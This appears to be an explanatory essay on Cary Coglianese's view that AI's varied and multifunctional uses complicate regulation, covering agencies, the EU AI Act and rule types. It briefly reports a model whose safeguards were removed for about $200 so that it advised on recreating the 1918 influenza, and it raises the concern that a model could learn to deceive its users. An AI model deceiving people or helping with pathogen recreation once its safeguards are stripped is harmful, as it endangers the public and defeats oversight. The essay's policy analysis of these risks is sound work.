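# Cary Coglianese on AI's heterogeneity and multifunctionality as a regulatory problem

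## What does Coglianese mean by AI's heterogeneity and multifunctionality?

The heterogeneity of artificial intelligence (AI) is the variety in AI tools, their uses and the problems they cause, together with their change over time. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania and directs its Penn Program on Regulation, considers this variety the main difficulty in regulating AI. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) ranks heterogeneity above two qualities that tend to worry the public more: AI systems work with some autonomy, and people struggle to see how the systems reach their results. He accepts that AI has both qualities.

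A regulator, a public body that makes and enforces rules for firms, writes each rule for a whole class of things, such as brakes or painkillers. That works well when the members of the class are much alike and cause known problems for known reasons. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI does not meet this condition because the tools and their problems vary, the cause of a problem may lie in the hardware, software, data or training, and all of this keeps changing.

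Colton Crum, the co-author, was a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Notre Dame when the Society for Risk Analysis announced that article in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). He and Coglianese have extended the argument to foundation models, which are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many later tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. They call AI "multifunctional" when it serves many purposes, including ones its developer did not foresee.

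### From "new tech" to foundation models

Coglianese set out the idea before ChatGPT's release, in his December 2021 essay *Regulating New Tech*. The essay covers digital technology in general and lists AI alongside cryptocurrency, gig labor, online retail and bioengineering. It describes new tech's "problem" problem, which is that regulators face many different problems at once, the problems change as the technology does, and society has not yet settled what it wants regulators to achieve. A phone's voice-activation algorithm raises different concerns from an algorithm in a hospital's life-support equipment, and social media raises others.

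That essay argued that the problems are varied and that nobody has defined them well. *Regulating Machine Learning*, published in February 2023, made variety its main concern and named it in the subtitle, "The Challenge of Heterogeneity". Coglianese also narrowed the subject to machine learning, the kind of AI in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. ChatGPT had been released less than three months earlier, and he mentioned it only in passing.

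In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) focus on such systems and argue that foundation models make an existing difficulty worse. PPC Land, in *Managing multifunctional AI requires flexible regulatory approaches, researchers say*, dates the chapter's first release to December 16, 2024, and the two posted it to the preprint server arXiv early the next year. They wrote it for *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, edited by Engel, Hacker and colleagues (2026). Oxford University Press scheduled the hardback for August 25, 2026.

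### The kinds of variety

"Use heterogeneity" means that people use AI for many different purposes. Hospitals use machine learning to find tumors, card companies to spot fraud, and political campaigns to decide where to advertise. In one of Coglianese's examples, a single carmaker may use one algorithm to automate some of the driving, others in its factories, and others to manage its supply chain.

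Design heterogeneity is variety in how engineers build the models. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a chain of simple questions, while a neural network passes signals through layers of small computing units called neurons. A large model may have billions of them. Two neural networks can also be quite different, because engineers choose how to arrange the neurons and which mathematical functions to put in them.

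Training adds more variety, even among networks with the same design. Engineers train a network by adjusting its neurons until it scores well on a loss function, a numerical measure of how far the model falls short on its task. Coglianese and Crum note that small choices in training, including how engineers shuffle and split the data, can change the results considerably. The data alone can also affect how a model behaves. Amazon trained an experimental hiring algorithm on past applications, which came overwhelmingly from men. The algorithm went on to favor men, and Amazon abandoned it.

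Problem heterogeneity is the variety of distinct risks that follows from the variety of uses. Coglianese and Crum compare two deaths. In Arizona in 2018, an autonomous vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing a dark street. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the human driver on board was reportedly watching television on her phone. In London, a coroner named social media as a contributing factor in the suicide of a 14-year-old girl, to whom recommendation algorithms had shown material about self-harm. Both cases involve AI, but they have almost nothing else in common that a safety rule could address. More testing at night might have saved the pedestrian, but it would not change what a platform recommends to a teenager.

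Some of the other failures they list are now old. They mention Microsoft's Bing chat of 2023, which could slide into racist and sexist language after fifteen or more questions, and early versions of ChatGPT that linked Muslims with terrorism. Developers have since replaced those models several times, and the chapter's remarks on the weaknesses of models are similarly dated. The cases still illustrate how different the harms can be.

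AI tools also change over time, in two ways. Developers sometimes replace the model behind a product but keep the product's name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Some algorithms also keep learning while in use, so their performance changes with new data even when nobody has released a new version.

The variety of AI's uses produces the variety of problems, since a tool that nobody used for hiring could not discriminate against job applicants. It also explains much of the technical variety. Coglianese and Crum attribute some of the technical differences between AI products to people using them in many places and for many purposes. As they describe training, the loss function has to represent the task, and the training data has to resemble the data the model will process in use. A new use therefore tends to bring a new data set and a new measure of success, and often a new design.

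Models that do the same task can pose different problems depending on the system that uses them. Coglianese takes an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which explained in 2022 that its image classification models all predict what a picture contains. One system uses such predictions to flag harmful content, and another uses them to recommend posts that a user might like. In the flagging system, a wrong prediction can leave a violent image up or take an innocent one down, while the same mistake in the recommender may only put a dull post in someone's feed. An inspector who examined the model without knowing which system used it could not tell which of these problems to worry about.

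### Many tools, or one tool with many purposes

Meta's classifiers have two known roles, both of which Meta chose. The central distinction in *Regulating Multifunctionality* concerns what happens when the number of roles is not fixed. Coglianese and Crum say heterogeneity in how AI is used has two sources, many tools that each serve one purpose and one tool that serves many purposes. Software that detects skin cancer or recommends films has a single purpose. A large language model that helps with research, coding and drafting is multifunctional.

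A hundred specialized tools and one general model could in principle cover the same hundred tasks, but the uses of the specialized tools are known earlier. The developer of a skin cancer detector chooses its purpose before any patient encounters it, so a regulator can work out from that purpose what may go wrong (a missed cancer, a needless biopsy) and what to test. Users choose the purpose of a foundation model later, and its possible uses, Coglianese and Crum write, are "limited mainly by the imagination of the individuals who prompt these models". Other firms also build the model into their own products. A regulator who wants to act in advance must therefore foresee uses that the developer has not foreseen either, which is harder than keeping up with a long list of specialized products. This difficulty also weakens several familiar kinds of rule.

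Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. They point out that policymakers devised many of their current tools with predictive AI in mind, which estimates, for instance, whether a borrower will repay. Those tools rest on assumptions about what an AI system is that may not hold for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same, because Meta's classifiers are predictive and have more than one role, and a firm can restrict a generative model to a single job.

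Tools with several functions are not new, and Coglianese and Crum use knives to explain their point. A plain knife can slice bread or wound someone. A Swiss army knife puts a blade, a screwdriver and a corkscrew in one handle, and its owner will find uses for them that the maker never considered. But foundation models "take multifunctionality to a new level altogether", as Coglianese and Crum write in a sentence PPC Land quotes from their chapter. An AI tool has far more uses and, unlike a knife, can change after its maker has finished it.

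OpenAI reports in *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) that after it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involved making, analyzing or finding media rose to 7.8 percent worldwide. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still more common, but multimedia was the fastest-growing use. Anyone who had assessed ChatGPT in March based on how people used it would soon have needed to reassess it.

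Coglianese and Crum hold in a footnote to the chapter that their analysis stands if one prefers to see AI as an agent. Readers might otherwise object that the comparison treats AI as a tool, when a growing number of systems carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The footnote seems right about the difficulty of foreseeing uses. An agent with a broad instruction picks its own intermediate steps, so its possible actions are, if anything, more numerous and less predictable than a chatbot's.

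### Why the uses matter to a regulator

Coglianese emphasizes uses because he sees regulation as a means of solving social and economic problems. By themselves, he writes, machine-learning algorithms are "just mathematical constructs". If only a few mathematicians ran them as a hobby, nobody would need a rule. He compares them with car parts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for parts because of what they do in a moving vehicle and how that affects the people in and around it. Algorithms likewise concern regulators because of the systems that contain them and the people those systems affect.

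Once uses are the starting point, the problems turn out to be mostly old acquaintances. Several are market failures, situations in which ordinary buying and selling serves the public badly:

- Market concentration and weak competition. Online retailers' pricing algorithms may contribute to anticompetitive behavior.
- Information asymmetry, where the seller knows much more than the buyer. Patients and consumers can rarely judge the algorithm inside a treatment or a product.
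- Externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction. A pedestrian whom a self-driving car puts at risk neither bought the car nor agreed to the risk.

Discrimination and privacy come under civil rights. Bias in an algorithm's data or design can carry over into hiring decisions. Privacy concerns include personal information in training data, algorithms that infer private facts the data does not contain, and tracking people through facial recognition. Coglianese adds concerns that don't fit neatly under these headings, such as ChatGPT's effect on education, the ownership of AI-generated art, and deepfake fraud. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of the essay in The Regulatory Review, he lists safety as a separate category. Specialized agencies already exist for most of these problems, which he uses as an argument against proposals for a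 single AI regulator.

Coglianese himself qualifies the claim that only uses create problems. A footnote in the 2023 essay sets aside the energy that computing consumes, which is an externality whatever the algorithm is for. Two years later, Coglianese and Crum wrote that oversight should also cover data acquisition and training, and that there is more reason to regulate a model built on copyrighted or improperly collected material. Such harms are done before anyone uses the model. They are probably a minority of the harms that concern him, but they matter particularly for foundation models, because a regulator can act on them without guessing what users will do.

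### Counting uses and risks

In their chapter, Coglianese and Crum support the claim of variety with a count of more than 1,300 AI uses by US federal civilian agencies in 2023. The government's own consolidated list for that year had roughly 700, according to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology. The gap probably comes from different counting methods. *Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government* (Coglianese and Fu, 2023) reports an earlier stage of the same count. It found 753 uses, of which 592 came from agencies' published inventories and 161 from web searches and law journals, and it left out defense and national security agencies. A 2020 study had found 157 uses.

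The 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of growth differ because sources give different totals for 2024. GovExec reports that the total more than doubled from 1,757. Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), puts the rise at 69 percent, which matches FedScoop's 2024 count of 2,133. Brookings also warns that agencies report their own uses, do so inconsistently, and have recently received clearer instructions, so some of the growth comes from better reporting.

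The variety of AI uses matters more to Coglianese's argument than their total number, and the inventory shows a wide variety. Brookings counts 170 uses in support of law enforcement at the Department of Justice and 166 in health and medicine at the Department of Veterans Affairs. But many others are back-office work, and agencies classed only 445 uses, about 12 percent, as high-impact, so the total, which is in the thousands, overstates the number of pressing regulatory problems.

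US federal agencies are shifting toward multifunctional AI tools. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that total reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6 percent of the total to 25 percent. This shift also makes the totals harder to interpret, because when an agency lists a general chatbot as one use, readers learn little about what its staff do with it.

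The chapter cites about a hundred categories of use for chatbots. The number comes from the writer Marc Zao-Sanders and reflects the length of his list, so there may well be more uses. Zao-Sanders (2025) sorted online posts into categories and again ranked a "top 100" in *How People Are Really Using Gen AI*. His next edition, *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*, opens with developments that had taken off within the year, including "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from plain-language requests, and companies' adoption of AI agents.

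In their 2025 article, Coglianese and Crum cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database with over 1,000 entries on AI risks. It had about 770 when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, now report 1,725, taken from 74 existing frameworks. The team built the database partly because researchers use different words for the same concern and the same word for different ones, so some entries probably duplicate others. Each new framework also adds to the total whether or not it describes a new risk. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts the entries by subject into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. That is still a lot for any one rule to cover, though far more manageable than the total number of entries suggests.

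## Can one law or one agency regulate AI?

In his 2023 essay, Coglianese says he thinks no single law or agency can regulate AI, because regulation has to fit the problem it addresses and AI's problems vary. Regulators need to know a field to write rules that fit its problems. Regulating algorithmic stock trading requires an understanding of financial markets, and regulating an AI diagnostic device requires an understanding of medicine. Governments already keep such knowledge in specialized agencies, which is why environmental regulators leave antitrust cases to others and why one firm may answer to several regulators. Coglianese believes no single AI agency could reproduce all that expertise.

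Coglianese and Crum write that no "single sweeping piece of legislation" will be sufficient for multifunctional AI, and neither will a single regulatory body. They compare this to knives, which different institutions govern in different ways. Airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, many governments restrict switchblades, hospitals count their scalpels after surgery, and the criminal law deals with stabbings.

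Nuclear power is the obvious counterexample, since it has its own regulator in the United States. Coglianese discusses it in his reply to Ted Lieu, a member of Congress who wrote in January 2023, "What we need is a dedicated agency to regulate A.I." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to consider many accident scenarios, but it oversees one industry and one fairly narrow problem, nuclear safety. An AI regulator would have to deal with banks, cars and hospitals. Coglianese agrees with Lieu that overseeing algorithms takes special technical skill, but he wants that skill inside the agencies that already know each field.

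Coglianese argues that a central agency would know too little about medicine or finance and that existing agencies know too little about AI, but he does not weigh one problem against the other. One could argue on his behalf that the existing agencies' lack of AI expertise is easier to fix, because much of what a specialist knows about AI applies across fields, whereas expertise in heart scans is no help with share trading.

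### Regulators that already know the field

Coglianese's examples come from road safety and medicine. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued guidance on autonomous vehicles in 2016 and later ordered manufacturers to report crashes. In early 2023 it prodded Tesla to recall more than 350,000 cars because of their driver-assistance software. The Food and Drug Administration drew up a plan for machine learning in medical devices, and in 2020 it authorized the first heart ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person doing the scan.

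In a newer case, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The department imposed the ban through the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Its stated grounds were where the cars had driven and the danger to the public, and a road regulator can judge both without examining the software.

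The department acted only after repeated incursions, which earlier corrective steps had not stopped. Its order also applies only in California. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The case supports Coglianese, but it is the easiest kind for his argument because a driving system has one purpose and a road agency already existed to oversee it.

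He concedes that existing agencies leave gaps. When he wrote, social media algorithms had largely escaped serious government oversight. He suggests that lawmakers could give such a problem to a regulator with relevant expertise or create a new body for it. He also accepts that a central expert body could advise the others, and he mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Other agencies could adapt its voluntary framework for managing AI risks to their own fields. But he rejects an "omnibus" regulator for every use of machine learning.

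In January 2026, sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented spread online, made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal and state officials condemned the images and some state attorneys general signaled investigations, but no US regulatory agency had officially responded, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The harm was an old one, but the tool was multifunctional, and apparently no federal agency regarded the problem as clearly its own.

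### What capacity do the agencies have?

Coglianese's plan requires agencies to have data scientists, computing infrastructure and enough contact with industry to learn how firms' algorithms work. Coglianese and Crum say agencies also need money and good leadership. Coglianese also wants regulators to use machine learning themselves. Some already use it to pick out firms that are probably breaking the rules, so that inspectors waste fewer visits on firms that comply. Agencies could run language-processing software over firms' risk plans to find the inadequate ones. Antitrust and securities regulators could use algorithms fast enough to detect collusive pricing or market manipulation by other algorithms.

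US agencies are adopting AI, but using a chatbot to draft documents does not give an agency anyone who can examine a carmaker's model. The federal inventory for 2025 listed thousands of AI uses. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, which disapproves, a White House memo known as M-25-21 pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly. Agencies also use AI to help write regulations, one of the subjects of Skerry's primer *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026).

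The signs on expertise are less encouraging. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, but give no staffing figures to support this judgment. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes a similar shortage among legislators and notes that many of the people who understand AI well already work for the companies with most at stake. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, but made no such request for the agencies that oversee cars, medicines or banks.

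If specialists are this scarce, the many agencies sharing oversight will compete for the same people, which is a fair argument for a central agency. Coglianese's advisory body would reduce the problem, though he says existing regulators would still have to build their own expertise.

### One model behind many uses

Suppose a hospital's note-taking software, a bank's help desk and a law firm's research tool all run on the same foundation model. If the model tends to produce false information, all three will have the same fault. Each firm's regulator might discover the fault and press that firm to fix it, but none of the three regulators oversees the developer, which could correct the model for everyone. Shur-Ofry adds in *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy* that a market's reliance on a few models can increase the risk to the whole system.

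Correcting a model at its source does not help when the model works well and the problem is how someone uses it, or when copies are already out of the developer's hands. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a Meta model for about $200. The original model had refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but the altered version gave advice on recreating it. Meta could not have repaired every altered copy afterwards, so a regulator concerned about this would have to act before release.

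Coglianese and Crum answer part of this objection. They would require developers to study how people may use their models and to manage the risks, subject to audits, rather than leave everything to the regulators of particular uses. But they do not name the agency that would oversee the developers. Relying on existing regulators helps less here than it does for cars, because a model developer is not, as such, a carmaker or a bank.

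Coglianese could reply that overseeing developers is one of the neglected problems for which he allows a new body. He does not make this argument himself, but it would be consistent with his essay. It would also give Lieu a good part of what he asked for, because the new agency would have power over the firms whose models underlie a great many uses. The nuclear comparison also looks better when applied to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US firms at the frontier at five to ten, a small group doing similar work, although their models can cause far more varied harms than a power plant can.

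### Regulating the technology

Arbel and colleagues want the law to cover AI "as a technology", from design and training to release, in addition to rules for particular uses. They give four reasons:

- Some risks are inherent in the technology. A highly capable autonomous system is hard to predict wherever it operates.
- There are so many risks that a separate law for each would be slow and costly and would leave gaps.
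- Developers cannot guarantee that people will use a general system as intended, and a released system is hard to contain.
- New harms will appear that nobody predicted, so the law needs a catch-all.

The second reason starts from Coglianese's own premise, the variety of risks, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He infers that no one body could have the expertise to apply all the rules needed, while they infer that legislators could never keep up with the work of enacting rules one problem at a time. Both can be right, because applying rules is a different task from enacting them.

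Their main instrument is a license, which a firm might need before it develops a new system or applies AI in a new context. One expert body could plausibly review how developers train and test their systems. But approving AI for each new context would bring back the difficulty Coglianese describes, since whoever approves a model for use in surgery has to know about surgery. He says less against licensing the development of new systems. He and Crum doubt that regulators could specify how to build a model, but a license need not specify this, and they do not discuss licensing developers.

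### How the EU AI Act acquired a second target

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act organized around risk and the intended purpose of each system. Lawmakers ran into the problem of general models partway through their work on it. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, calls the EU's approach "horizontal", meaning it treats AI as one kind of thing with common causes of harm. He contrasts it with the context-specific approach of the United States and the United Kingdom, which is closer to Coglianese's.

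Then ChatGPT arrived, with no single purpose to classify. Writing for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models. The Council, which represents the member governments, preferred self-regulation under a code of conduct, and the Commission proposed heavier burdens for the most capable models. The final Act, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of such models have basic duties, such as documentation, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have to do more.

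The Commission sorts the models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations. Its guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold of 10^23, above which a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, usually counts as general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much compute its training used, because its range is too narrow.

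Developers can easily report compute, but it is a rough guide to danger. Lenhart and colleagues note that better data or design can make a model more capable without more compute, and that firms may aim to stay just below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell under the threshold of 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Such models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include that computation.

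The older, purpose-based part of the Act is also hard to apply to general models. Lenhart and colleagues repeat Boine and Rolnick's example of a schoolteacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. This use may turn the model into a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then take on a provider's duties. If the developer had those duties instead, it would have to predict every classroom, clinic and court where someone might use the model.

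The EU's AI Act supports Coglianese's view that a rule based on known purposes works poorly for multifunctional AI. It also shows that one law can cover both uses and models, but this does not refute Coglianese and Crum, who claim only that no single law is *sufficient*. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, a job that their chapter does not assign to anyone.

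### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop compute as the main test and regulate the company. In their illustrative wording, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare such firms with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become riskier after it ships. They think the same is true of AI developers, because a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff can do harm that no inspection of a finished model would reveal.

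They also object to relying on rules for how AI is used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will have little chance of noticing, and they may be the ones it deceives. Like Coglianese and Crum, they assume that legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general model. Rules for uses can also apply very widely. Under a Texas bill of 2025, they argue, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. This example counts mostly against a single law covering every consequential use, which Coglianese would presumably oppose too. The point about deception is harder for him to answer, because knowledge of medicine or finance would not help an agency detect it.

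A spending threshold would miss dangerous models from developers that spend less, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. They have no good answer if such models are common. Because their proposal leaves out single-purpose AI, it could operate alongside Coglianese's specialized agencies.

### A new agency or the existing ones?

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the White House advises Congress against setting up a new federal agency to write rules for AI. It would leave the work to regulators that already know their fields and to standards led by industry. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes the framework as a direct follow-up to a December 2025 executive order.

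That is close to Coglianese's position on who should regulate, but the White House presents it as a way to remove barriers to innovation and keep the country ahead in AI. The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. With no new federal body and no state rules, oversight of developers would depend on industry standards and whatever powers existing federal agencies already have.

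The Commerce Department used one such power in June 2026, when it invoked export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite the episode as an example of "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government handles new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. In their essay, published on December 2, they call for a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect data.

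Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a weaker alternative, an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart consider this insufficient, arguing that the authority works only because it enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even Hassabis's proposal went too far for some in the industry. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

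Coglianese treats regulatory gaps as exceptions in a system that mostly works, but he defends this view only lightly, and his best examples are agencies with strong powers over a physical product. Ramzanali and Lenhart challenge it by pointing to data brokers, cloud computing, app stores and search engines, markets that AI depends on and that, in their view, the United States never properly regulated. If they are right, expertise alone will not be enough, because an agency with many experts can still lack the legal power to act.

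Coglianese does not say so in these texts, but he could answer that an agency for safety, competition and data protection would need three kinds of expertise and would overlap with the antitrust authorities. Much would depend on the agency's design, which its supporters have not settled. In March 2026, Lenhart and Ramzanali's *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026 Research Agenda* still listed as open questions whether a commission or a single director should lead the agency and how to keep the industry from capturing it.

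## Which kinds of rule fail when a tool has many uses?

An agency that oversees a general model, whether existing or new, still has to choose what kind of rule to write. Coglianese and Crum think prescriptive rules fit multifunctional AI worst. They consider performance standards, disclosure and liability only somewhat more promising, and they prefer rules that make firms manage their own risks. Most of their reasoning is about what a regulator would have to know in advance.

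### Prescriptive rules

A prescriptive rule specifies how a product must be designed or how a firm must act. For AI, that could mean a list of permitted algorithms and mathematical functions, or of permitted ways to use them. Whoever writes the list has to know which designs are safe, what people will do with the model, and what may go wrong. Even the developer of a foundation model lacks some of this knowledge.

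Knowledge of which design works best also goes out of date quickly. Convolutional networks, which filter an image for edges, textures and colors, dominated computer vision for a long time. Then engineers tried transformers, which were designed for language, on images, and the results surprised them. A rule requiring convolutional networks would have blocked the use of transformers.

In their 2025 article, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on all racial variables. Suppose a lender's model never receives an applicant's race but learns that past borrowers from certain postal codes repaid less often, so it gives lower scores to everyone who lives there. If most of those residents are Black, the lender has obeyed the ban and still treats Black applicants worse. Banning postal codes as well would help only until the model used another variable that correlates with race. The ban can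 even do harm, because a developer with no data on race cannot easily check whether the model treats one group worse than another.

EU lawmakers have moved in the direction this argument suggests. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. If the processing is strictly necessary, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, extends this permission beyond high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

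Coglianese and Crum cite another part of Article 10, on the "statistical properties" of training data, as an example of a fixed rule. The rule is looser than they suggest, because it sets no figure and requires properties that are "appropriate" for the people on whom a firm intends to use the system. That gives the developer of a hiring tool some guidance, but the developer of a general model cannot say who all those people will be. The rule has not yet taken effect. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026).

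Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring. A ban requires less knowledge than a design rule, because lawmakers can name a use they reject without understanding how any model works. But a ban is harder to write when the same tool has thousands of other uses.

The newest ban in Article 5 shows the difficulty, because it took effect on December 2, 2026, about a year after the harm that prompted it began. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It followed the scandal over Grok's sexual images, which began in late 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images alone at 23,000 or more. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission did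 not include the ban in its November 2025 proposal, and the Council added it the following March.

The ban is simple for an app whose purpose is to undress people in images, but banning every general model that could produce such an image might remove many image generators from the market. The drafters therefore added a separate test, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The provider of a general tool breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the law's recitals mention possible safeguards, including filtering the training data and screening prompts and outputs, but the test doesn't specify which of these a provider must use. The EU therefore has a prescriptive rule for single-purpose apps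 and a standard of reasonableness for general tools, which must be applied case by case. This is good evidence for Coglianese and Crum's view, although it also shows that lawmakers can forbid one particular harm from a general tool.

They accept that narrow prescriptive rules can work. For example, a regulation could require developers to make a chatbot give crisis hotline details when a user asks for self-harm instructions. Here the regulator knows what the danger is, when it arises and what a sensible response would be.

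The chapter is less consistent about single-purpose tools. Early on, it says regulators can often describe a well-designed one in detail, down to the model's architecture. Later, it says regulators can't realistically specify how to build "any type of AI". The later view is closer to Coglianese's 2023 essay, which rejects one-size-fits-all design rules for machine learning in general.

### Performance standards

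A performance standard specifies a result and leaves the design to the firm, so the variety of designs matters much less. Coglianese says such a standard requires a regulator that can state the result in clear terms that can be monitored, and that has the capacity to monitor it.

Car brakes meet both conditions. A regulator can measure a car's stopping distance without knowing whether software helped stop it. Coglianese and Crum note that an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably face the same test as any other. The purpose of brakes also stays the same after the sale.

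Their restaurant example shows how a standard can fail when a tool's purpose changes. A restaurant uses a foundation model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A regulator could require, for example, that no more than one order in a hundred reach the kitchen wrong. The restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. An error rate that was only a nuisance for orders could now be deadly. The model itself may not have changed, so a regulator who watched only for new versions would see no reason to test it again. The model might also insult a customer, which accuracy tests for orders and allergens would not detect.

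Coglianese and Crum conclude that performance standards will be incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance. That is true, but the example does not show that standards are infeasible. Food allergens are a familiar danger, so a food regulator could require any system that answers questions about them to pass a test, whatever model it runs on. Coglianese and Crum accept that a standard may work when a firm limits a general model to one job, such as checking legal citations. The regulator would still have to find out that the restaurant had given the model a new job, and a standard for restaurants places no duty on the developer, who supplies the same model for many other jobs.

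Writing a standard for the model itself is harder still. Voluntary guidelines tend to call for "fair" or "safe" algorithms, principles that Coglianese considers far from operational. Fairness, for instance, has several measures that conflict. If two groups of applicants repay loans at different rates, a lender generally cannot both approve the same share of each group and make mistakes about each equally often, and the word "fair" does not settle which it should choose. On safety, Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough. The answer for brakes can be a stopping distance, but for a chatbot someone would first have to choose what to count (harmful answers per million, perhaps, or injuries per year), and the best choice depends on the use.

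Researchers had made progress on such questions for models with a known task. A January 2024 commentary from Brookings, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, gives lending as the standard case, since a lending model has fixed inputs and predicts one thing. A general model's task varies even within a single field. In hiring, an employer may use one to rate applicants or summarize interviewers' notes, while applicants use it to write cover letters and their former bosses use it to write references. A test for bias in ratings would reveal little about bias in summaries. Brookings adds that only the companies selling access to the models have the data to describe broadly how people use them.

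### Disclosure

Coglianese and Crum distinguish between telling people that AI is present ("existence disclosure") and publishing evidence of how well it works ("performance disclosure").

Existence disclosure suits general models because it requires almost no forecasting. A diner who knows that software answered the allergy question can check with the kitchen and report a wrong answer. The EU's transparency duties, which are of this kind, have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The Omnibus gave the makers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to mark their output as artificial. But it did not defer the duties for AI that interacts directly with people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. However, a notice gives no information about how reliable a system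 is, and people may start to ignore notices once they appear nearly everywhere.

Performance disclosure usually takes the form of a model card, a short report on a model's properties and test results. People sometimes compare these cards to nutrition labels, which work partly because the same few quantities matter for almost any food. But Coglianese doubts that regulators could find one measure of outcomes for all algorithms and uses. Regulators would have to decide which problems to test for, as they would with a performance standard.

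Firms may also game the tests. A firm could invent its results, or it could find ways to score well while doing less about the real problem, for instance by training its model on questions very like those in a published test. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a stark example of gaming. The company's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution during the test.

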